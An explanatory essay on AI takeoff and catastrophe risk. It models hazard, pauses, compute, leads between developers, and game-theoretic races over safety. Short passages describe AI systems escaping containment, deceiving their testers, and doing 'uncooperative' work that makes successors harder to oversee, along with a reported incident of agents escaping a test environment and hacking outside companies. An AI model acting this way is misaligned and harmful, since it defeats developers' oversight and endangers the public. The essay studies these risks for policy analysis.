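# How trailing developers and deliberate slowdowns change catastrophe risk in an AI takeoff

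## Takeoff, leaders, followers and how risk is counted

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, so each generation speeds up the next. Several companies, and at least two countries, are competing to build the most capable systems. If the leader slows down while the others do not, does the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, fall or rise? The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, traces that danger to misalignment, in which an AI system works towards ends its makers did not want. Gan expects the danger to grow with capability, since stronger models would be misaligned more often and be harder to contain.

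Intuitively, slowing down should reduce risk, because safety research takes time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent that time on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

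The opposite intuition is that a slowdown may hand the lead to someone less careful. *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes calls to slow down because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China. Many people hold both views at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down but also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each player does better by defecting.

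Each intuition depends on an assumption that could be false. Extra months lower risk only if safety research produces better protections in that time. People who fear losing the lead assume that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Going further requires measuring the takeoff, the distance between rivals and the risk.

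### The takeoff period

An AI developer's main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Developers use compute to serve customers, to do safety research and to do capability research, which makes models stronger. Much capability research is software engineering, so an AI that writes good software speeds up the development of its successor. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much that automation speeds up capability progress.

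The *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, simulates this process. In the model, AI first takes over coding, which lets a developer set up experiments faster. This gain is limited because experiments also need compute, and faster coding does not supply more chips. AI then improves at what the modellers call research taste: choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste produces more progress with the same chips. But ideas also become harder to find, so each further gain takes more research effort than the last.

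Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in *d* months, and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. If *b* is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into *d*/(1 − *b*) months. With *b* = 0.5, that is twice the time of the first doubling. Real systems would hit some limit first, but progress until then would be very fast. If *b* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the acceleration fades unless the developer adds compute. Runs of the AI Futures Model range from a takeoff lasting months to one that fades and has to wait for more chips.

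Two milestones mark off the takeoff period:

- The **Automated Coder** is an AI that fully automates software engineering. It could replace a developer's entire coding staff.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a practical test, the AI Futures Project asks whether the system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States.

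The takeoff period runs from the first milestone to the second. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from summer 2026, the team's median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, and a worked example has a takeoff period of 1.5 years at full speed. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts takeoff from a later milestone, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, up to superintelligence and beyond. Two forecasts of "takeoff length" may therefore cover different stretches of progress.

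Length is the number of months from start to end. Shape is where in those months the progress falls. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts capability on an index from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and assumes that

pace of progress = research productivity × √(compute spent on research).

Productivity rises tenfold between the two milestones because better models do better research. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year and grows about 2.8-fold in 18 months. The index's growth rate is the product of the two, so the index climbs about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. On Gan's path, it reaches the halfway mark at about month 15, compared with month 9 in a steady 18-month takeoff, which leaves only about three months for the second half.

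The index is a modelling device, and its curve, including the tenfold rise, is assumed rather than observed. But the shape matters for any policy that adds time, because an extra month near the start would involve very different AI systems from an extra month near the end.

### Leaders and followers

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI, and a follower is one that trails it. The gap between them in months can be measured in two ways, which give different results.

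The raw lead is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. If a follower reaches in December a level that the leader reached in June, the raw lead is six months. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American raw lead over China is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

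The second figure is larger because part of the follower's speed comes from the leader. Followers read published methods, steal secrets and train their models on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Progress gained in these ways is called diffusion. Once the leader stops, it produces nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. The longer lag shows how much diffusion helps, but it is not a catch-up time, because it describes a China without American help and catch-up time starts from China's actual position.

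Analysts can estimate a raw lead from test scores. For example, a 2026 forecast update from the AI Futures Project cites a gap of about seven months between the United States and China on an index that combines many benchmarks. Catch-up time is a matter of judgment because no leader has stopped.

A lead measured in months doesn't show how far apart two developers are in capability. If a follower retraces Gan's 18-month path exactly six months late, it trails by about 0.10 on the capability index when the leader is at month 6. When the leader finishes at month 18, the follower is still six months behind but trails by about 0.71, most of the distance between the two milestones. A lead in months also leaves out resources. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American edge over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months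 of research.

Leaders and followers can be companies or countries, and what a slowdown can achieve depends on which they are. Companies in one country compete for customers and commercial leadership under a government that can bind them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models that contest and compares racing companies with companies under a common rule that limits development equally for all of them. No authority has that power over both the United States and China. Either can slow its own companies, but to slow both, the two governments must agree (or happen to choose similar policies) and have some way to check each other.

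That makes domestic action easier to start but more limited in reach. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. But a domestic limit can also slow a foreign follower that never agreed to it, because a rule that slows every American company leaves Chinese companies with weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

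### From monthly danger to a probability

A takeoff lasts many months, and control could fail in any of them. Modellers describe this danger with a hazard, which is the chance that catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. The hazard for month 10, for example, applies only if the world got through the first nine.

Write λ(*t*) for the hazard at month *t*. Adding it up over a period of *T* months gives the cumulative hazard:

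H = ∫₀ᵀ λ(*t*) d*t*

To turn H into a probability, let Q be the chance that no catastrophe has happened so far. Q starts at 1 and shrinks at the rate λQ, since only the cases still safe can fail. The solution is Q = exp(−H), so the probability of catastrophe over the period is

P = 1 − exp(−H).

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding the monthly hazards would give 12 percent, which counts some danger in months after a catastrophe has already happened.

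The correction is small only when risk is low. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a full-speed takeoff has an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard H of ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers P to 50 percent, a fall of 25 percentage points. Halving the hazard of 0.12 in the one-year example lowers P from about 11 to about 6 percent. Two policies that cut hazard by the same proportion can therefore change the probability of catastrophe by very different amounts, depending on how dangerous the takeoff was to begin with.

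Cumulative hazards can be added across developers, as long as each developer's hazard counts only the danger from its own systems. If three companies each incur a hazard of 1 percent a month, their combined hazard is 3 percent a month. Over 18 months, H is 0.54 and P is about 42 percent. A monthly limit that sounds strict for one company can therefore leave a large total risk. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about its own example, in which a cap of roughly 1 percent per company per month goes with a total risk of around 40 percent. It calls that threshold enormously high, and notes that American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

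Hazard can vary during a takeoff. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the capability index, which covers the last three months of the 18-month path. The hazard then averages about 2.3 percent a month for the first 15 months and about 35 percent a month for the last three. The chance of catastrophe is only 29 percent by month 15, compared with 75 percent by the end, so such a takeoff would look fairly safe for most of its length.

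Total risk also depends on when the counting stops. Gan counts hazard only until the end of the takeoff period, assuming that a top-expert-dominating AI still under human control could help align its successors. Any danger after that would add to every total. It is also hard to say when a catastrophe has occurred, because a loss of control would probably take many steps. The AI Futures Project mentions early thresholds, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, and late ones, such as more than a billion deaths. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before a late threshold is reached.

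### Where the numbers come from

Game theorists study what each developer would choose given what its rivals choose, often with models derived from economists' work on patent races. Their results explain why a developer might race even when it would prefer that everyone slowed down. Simulations such as the AI Futures Model track compute, research and capability month by month, and researchers rerun them with many different inputs to see which matter. Behavioural experiments put people into simplified races and record how much safety they trade for speed. These show how players behave under the game's rules and rewards, which differs from how a company's board or a government would behave.

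Written scenarios tell a story with specific actors and dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as delaying superintelligence to 2040. The dates make a scenario partly testable. The AI Futures Project compared its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with actual events and judged that they had moved at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed.

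Nobody can grade the catastrophe probabilities in that way. No AI catastrophe of this kind has occurred, so there is no record for estimating the hazard, and a single catastrophe would be irreversible. Near misses help only a little. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The incident is evidence that agents can escape their developer's control for a time, but it is not enough to estimate the monthly chance of losing control permanently.

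The inputs to these models are mostly judgments. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It offered the 75 percent risk for a full-speed takeoff as an example, and Gan then fitted a model to reproduce that figure, with 25 percent as a lower case. The 75 percent that Gan's model returns therefore just repeats its input. The informative output is how much the risk changes when a developer slows down, which depends heavily on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured that protection in units of hazard.

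## When slowing down lowers risk for a single developer

A developer with no rivals could slow down as much as it liked, but the effect on catastrophe risk would depend on what it achieved in the extra months. Gan works this out for a single developer going from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. How the developer splits compute among customers, capability research and safety research determines how fast capability rises and how much protection builds up in the meantime.

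### Capability and safety knowledge

Write *K* for compute and *F* for the capability index. The research share *x* is the fraction of compute that goes to capability research, and the safety share *s* is the fraction that goes to safety research. At full speed, Gan's developer has a research share of 50 percent and a safety share of 5 percent, and serves customers with the other 45 percent. In these symbols, Gan's formula for the pace of progress is

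d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where φ(*F*) is the research productivity of an AI at capability *F*. Because of the square root, a developer has to cut its research share to a quarter to halve its pace. A pause sets the share to zero.

The developer's compute quadruples in a year whether or not it slows down. If it waits a year, it can then retrace the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It reaches every capability level exactly 12 months late and can use the remaining compute for safety research or customers.

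Safety research adds to safety knowledge, *S*, which consists of methods for aligning AI models, seeing inside them and testing them. It grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = σ × *y*(*s*).

Here σ is the safety yield, the knowledge gained per month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The multiplier *y* equals 1 at that share and rises with diminishing returns as the share grows. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer also learns by studying the models it has deployed. Under these assumptions, moving all compute into safety research multiplies its share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74, so extra compute is a poor substitute for more time.

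*S* is measured by the protection it gives. The model multiplies every hazard by exp(−*S*), so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves the hazard. In the basic version of the model, knowledge gained from a weak AI protects just as well against a strong one.

### State hazard and step hazard

At any moment, the hazard is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × exp(−*S*).

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the state hazard, which comes from running an AI of a given capability. For example, an AI agent that would escape its data centre if it found an unguarded opening has more chances to find one the longer it runs. The second term is the step hazard, which comes from moving to a stronger AI. For example, a training run might produce a model that can deceive its testers in an unexpected way. That danger depends on how much capability has increased, and is the same whether the developer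 took one month or six to get there.

Slowing down by itself adds state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Suppose a developer crosses a stretch of capability in five months, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a total step hazard of 0.15. Its cumulative hazard is 5 × 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.25. At half the speed, the crossing takes ten months and the cumulative hazard rises to 10 × 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.35. The slower crossing is safer only if the extra safety knowledge cuts that total by more than about 29 percent.

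Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish the same two kinds of danger in technology generally. They start from the claim that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will end in either lasting safety or catastrophe. If all the danger is state risk and the levels of technology beyond the perilous ones are safe, slowing down is a mistake because it keeps humanity at the perilous levels for longer. Step risk alone gives no reason to slow down either, since humanity takes the same steps at any speed.

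In Gan's model, delay lowers risk only because safety knowledge improves with time. The model leaves out the possibility that hurried steps are more dangerous than careful ones, for instance because testers have less time with each new system. If step hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, going slower would reduce risk even without advances in safety research.

### The value of a month

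Suppose the developer pauses briefly and then carries on exactly as it would have done, only later. Let *A* be the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, *w* the hazard per month of standing still with the current AI, and *m* the safety knowledge gained per month of the pause. The cut in cumulative hazard per month of delay is then

value of a month = *mA* − *w*.

A month's delay adds a month of exposure to the current AI, but the new knowledge removes a fraction *m* of all the hazard ahead. If safety research yields nothing, *m* is zero and the value of the month is −*w*, because the delay has only prolonged exposure to a dangerous system.

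At the start of the takeoff period, Gan's example has *A* = 1.386, *w* = 0.00235 and *m* = 0.086, so the value of a month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Exposure hardly matters here because the first AI in the takeoff is far less dangerous than its successors. A month's delay would break even with a yield of only 0.0017, about a fiftieth of the assumed yield. In this example, an early pause lowers risk unless safety research is almost useless, though the size of the benefit is much less certain.

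Pausing helps less later in the takeoff, because the current AI becomes more dangerous to keep running and less hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. With the usual safety share, a pause lowers risk until month 15.9 of 18 and raises it after that. If the developer moves its idle research compute into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and a pause helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and a pause stops helping at month 14.8.

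### A 12-month pause, worked through

A one-year pause at the very start, with safety research at its usual share, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. At a yield of 0.086 a month, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Over 12 months *S* grows by 1.03, which multiplies the hazard of the takeoff itself by exp(−1.03), or 0.356, and so reduces it from 1.386 to 0.493. Exposure during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−0.511), or 40 percent.

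Gan chose the yield of 0.086 to make the answer 40 percent, so this example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that a year's pause would have such an effect.

The 40 percent, the 18 months and the 75 percent all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example of August 2026. In it, outside assessors judge that regulation could reduce the risk to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The AI Futures Project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

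The example also describes a system in which assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, rather than a 12-month pause. The AI Futures Project expects such a cap to encourage companies to withdraw misaligned models, choose designs that are easier to inspect and spend more on monitoring. Gan attributes the whole fall in risk to a year of ordinary safety research. If these other measures account for part of the fall, a month of research is worth less than 0.086.

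The answer is sensitive to that number. The table repeats the calculation with other yields, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Safety yield per month | Cumulative hazard with a 12-month pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 0.043 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 0.086 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.172 | 0.19 | 17% |

### Compute that accumulates during a pause

The calculation above assumes that compute stays constant during the pause. If chips keep arriving and the developer resumes spending its usual share of compute on research, it advances faster than it would have without the pause and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels.

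Gan isolates this effect by setting the safety yield to zero. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody learns anything during the pause. After month 12.8, such a pause raises the risk. In a steady slowdown, where the developer holds its research share at 7.7 percent throughout, the takeoff lasts 30 months, the developer spends longer at every level, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

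Those 4.7 points are unreliable because they depend on the assumption that each step in capability is no more dangerous when taken quickly than when taken slowly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) fears that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it could bring an explosive advance, riskier than steady progress would have been. A developer could avoid this by advancing after the pause only as fast as it would have at full speed without one, but it would have to keep much of its new compute out of capability research.

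### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that slows its leading developer might want to promise that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a set number of months late. The limit on delay represents the threat from the rival, who could overtake if the delay grew too long. But the government has to make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

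Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, following the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. The ceiling on state hazard is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

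Even with all compute in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted yield, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and the developer may delay it by up to 12, which leaves 30 months for the research. If the yield of safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times Gan's fitted value, no policy can complete the task within the permitted delay. At half the fitted value, the research alone would take more than 34 months.

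That is a minimum, because a developer with all its compute in safety research would make no progress on capability. Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay that comes close to it. The developer does only safety research for the first 12 months, then retraces the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its compute and puts the other 87.5 percent into safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Whether any policy can keep them between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question. Most of the gap arises because the minimum ignores step hazard, which doubles the final hazard on the replayed path and so requires one more halving.

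At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had over five years. Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss from keeping the promises. A government that could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could have the developer learn for only 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

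These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that early knowledge keeps its value. If half of it became useless by the end of the takeoff, learn-then-replay would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity. The second is that the ceiling moves with the overall risk. Gan gets the same thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 when full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because the ceiling falls with it.

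A ceiling can also increase the risk. A hazard held just under 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan simulates a developer that slows down whenever it would otherwise breach the ceiling. With safety research at a quarter of the fitted productivity, the ceiling delays development by more than four years. If the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the probability of catastrophe rises to 95 percent, because the developer spends so long at dangerous levels.

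### Whether safety knowledge grows by the month

All these results assume that safety knowledge accumulates with time. It could instead depend mainly on AI progress, since AI systems do a growing share of safety research and each new generation brings new problems to find.

The research group EleutherAI has a model based on that view. It divides the AI labour that produces future AI into a cooperative part and an uncooperative part, and the uncooperative part makes later systems harder to oversee and correct. Developers find and fix some of the bad behaviour, but growing automation creates new places where it can go unnoticed. With the group's central inputs, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent, above the 10 percent that EleutherAI treats as high risk.

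The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so the same events happen in the same order whether takeoff is fast or slow. If monitoring and repair slow down along with everything else, a slowdown only postpones the outcome. The share falls below 10 percent if developers do about three times as much monitoring for each unit of AI progress, or fix known problems about six times as fast.

A slowdown can lower risk if capability research slows while safety work continues at full speed. EleutherAI applies its model to the ending of *AI 2027* in which the leading developer slows down. It interprets this ending to mean that AI progress falls to about a tenth of its former pace and safety investment rises about tenfold. If ten times the investment yields only √10 times the output, each unit of AI progress gets about 32 times as much detection and repair. EleutherAI calculates that a 30-fold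 increase would hold the uncooperative share to just over 10 percent, even if most cooperative AI work accidentally produced uncooperative successors. The model fits the scenario only loosely because EleutherAI had to infer the inputs from a story. But in this model, most of the improvement comes from the slower pace of AI progress.

### Whether to pause early or late

The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AIs could help with alignment and governance. Bostrom also recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. In Gan's basic example, the best time to pause is at the very beginning. These recommendations rest on different assumptions about safety research and the danger of waiting.

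Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the actual system to work on. He assumes progress is very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about another year, after which the easy gains run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts from a few months to a few years.

Bostrom's pauses are also short because he is trying to maximise the length and quality of life of people alive today. During a pause, people die of ordinary causes that a superintelligence might cure. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once would be better for existing people than never launching, as long as the chance of annihilation was below 97 percent. Gan, by contrast, counts only the probability of catastrophe during the takeoff. Bostrom's shorter pauses therefore don't imply that longer ones would make an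 AI catastrophe more likely.

A simpler rule, which Bostrom attributes to earlier work, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background hazard of other catastrophes while waiting. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing by the same percentage each year as the yearly background hazard. Suppose the launch risk shrinks by 20 percent a year and the background hazard is 1 percent a year. Waiting is then better until the launch risk falls to about 5 percent. With a lower background hazard, it would be better to wait longer.

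Gan tests the argument for waiting by varying the assumptions about how much the safety yield rises during the takeoff and how much early knowledge survives to the end. In each case the developer pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute into safety and then follows the full-speed path.

| Safety yield at the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall in risk at the best start |
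|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only when both assumptions change, and even then it gains just three points. By month 9.2, half the takeoff's time has passed, but capability has covered less than a fifth of its range. A pause then gives the final AI about 39 percent more protection than the same pause at the start, because the research is more productive and less of it goes out of date.

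A pause right at the end does badly in Gan's model because the nearly finished AI is dangerous to keep running. At full speed, its state hazard reaches about 0.60 a month, which would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month if nothing changed. Bostrom instead assumes that researchers can study a finished system in constrained conditions, so most of the AI risk comes at launch. The case for a late pause therefore depends largely on how well a developer can contain a very capable AI while studying it. Containment would be especially hard if the AI were already running the developer's research.

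Gan's choice to stop counting danger when the takeoff ends also favours early pauses. If the danger continued, knowledge gained near the end would still reduce risk long afterwards, and late pauses would look better.

A late pause also has to begin before the hazard gets too high. With the assumptions in the table's last row and a hazard ceiling of 0.15 a month, Gan finds that only pauses starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both commitments. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough lasting protection for the final stretch, and a later one begins after the developer has exceeded the ceiling.

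Bostrom worries that pausing too early will seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. The AI Futures Project worries instead that a government which plans to wait may change its mind, or may not agree that the moment has come until AI has already passed more dangerous levels. It favours trying moderate limits now, partly so that regulators learn how to run stricter ones.

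Bostrom also considers letting test results set the length of the pause. Researchers would test the system each time safety work had cut its risk by another fifth, and the developer would launch sooner if the system kept passing. The tests are crude, and detect a terrible system more reliably than they distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Using them still gives a better expected outcome than a fixed schedule, provided the developer is willing to keep waiting when the system fails.

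## Why developers in a race take more risk

A developer with no rivals loses only time by being cautious. In a race, a cautious developer may also lose the prize for arriving first, and it may still suffer a catastrophe that a rival causes. Competition raises the risk in most game-theoretic models of this situation, but game theorists disagree about which races are the most dangerous.

### Trading safety for speed

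Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

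A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with lowering safety. When *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that lowering safety rarely changes who wins.

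The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, so the team gains ε*s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now ε more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 1/2, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster.

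Each team then has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have won half the time with no danger, for a payoff of 0.5. Neither team will stay at complete safety, though, because a team that cuts safety slightly gains ε in expected payoff and loses only ε/2.

When both teams know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can match the leader's score only by accepting a safety level of *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. The follower's chance of success is then also *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to compete. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The average gap between two such teams is 1/3, so the average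 risk is 67 percent.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this race and three variations.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Capability range *µ* | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

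Risk falls when teams are less hostile or when capability matters more. Extra teams usually increase risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (large *µ*). In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams do not know how close their rivals are, because a team that learns a rival is close behind gains a reason to cut safety. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) attribute part of this result to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their two-player model, luck also affects who wins, and a race is more decisive when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more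 dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, public knowledge is often safer, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less fiercely.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the overall risk depends more on the loser's precautions, because losers tend to be weaker competitors who have cut more corners, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's safety work. This version seems to fit AI better, since a company that comes second still has a powerful system.

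### When a follower cuts corners

In these models each team chooses its safety level once. In a real race, a state that is behind can also wait and hope to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), another preliminary draft, models two states that gain technical knowledge over time, at a pace that depends partly on luck. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race and also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely and win.

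Each state values winning at 0, losing at −*e* and a disaster at −1, with *e* below 1. Both states would therefore rather lose than cause a disaster, but a state that expects to lose may still gamble. Suppose the follower is sure to lose if it waits, while deploying now would give it a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of changing nothing, in which case it still loses. Waiting is then worth −*e* and one attempt is worth −0.2 − 0.5*e*, so the attempt is better whenever *e* is above 0.4. In the full model the follower might catch up by waiting, which makes waiting more attractive than in this example.

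Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners while it is behind, and the danger falls once it catches up. A leader that slows down could therefore make its follower either more or less reckless. Greater hostility never lowers the risk in this model.

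In the same model, safety research can make a disaster more likely, because states may respond to a safer technology by deploying versions they would otherwise have held back. In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent the follower holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. Research that cut the risk from just above one of these thresholds to just below it would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though larger improvements would eventually reduce it again. A calculation for a single developer on a fixed path misses this effect because it assumes that each safety advance only reduces risk.

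### The number of competitors

Companies also have to divide limited resources between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

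Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing. As a made-up example, suppose a safe win is worth 10 to a firm, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −20, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and letting a rival win is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if it expects a rival to build it anyway, it would rather build it first. Dziuda gives this reasoning for why firms would still race in the University of Chicago public policy school's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026). The school adds that this may explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development.

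The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry with few firms, it can also make AGI safer when it arrives, because developers have enough for safety work as well as capability work. Above the critical number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on compute could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry and lower it in a crowded one.

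Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower and safer approach. If its competitors believe the commitment, they slow down too. This runs counter to the common fear that a cautious firm will lose the race to a reckless one.

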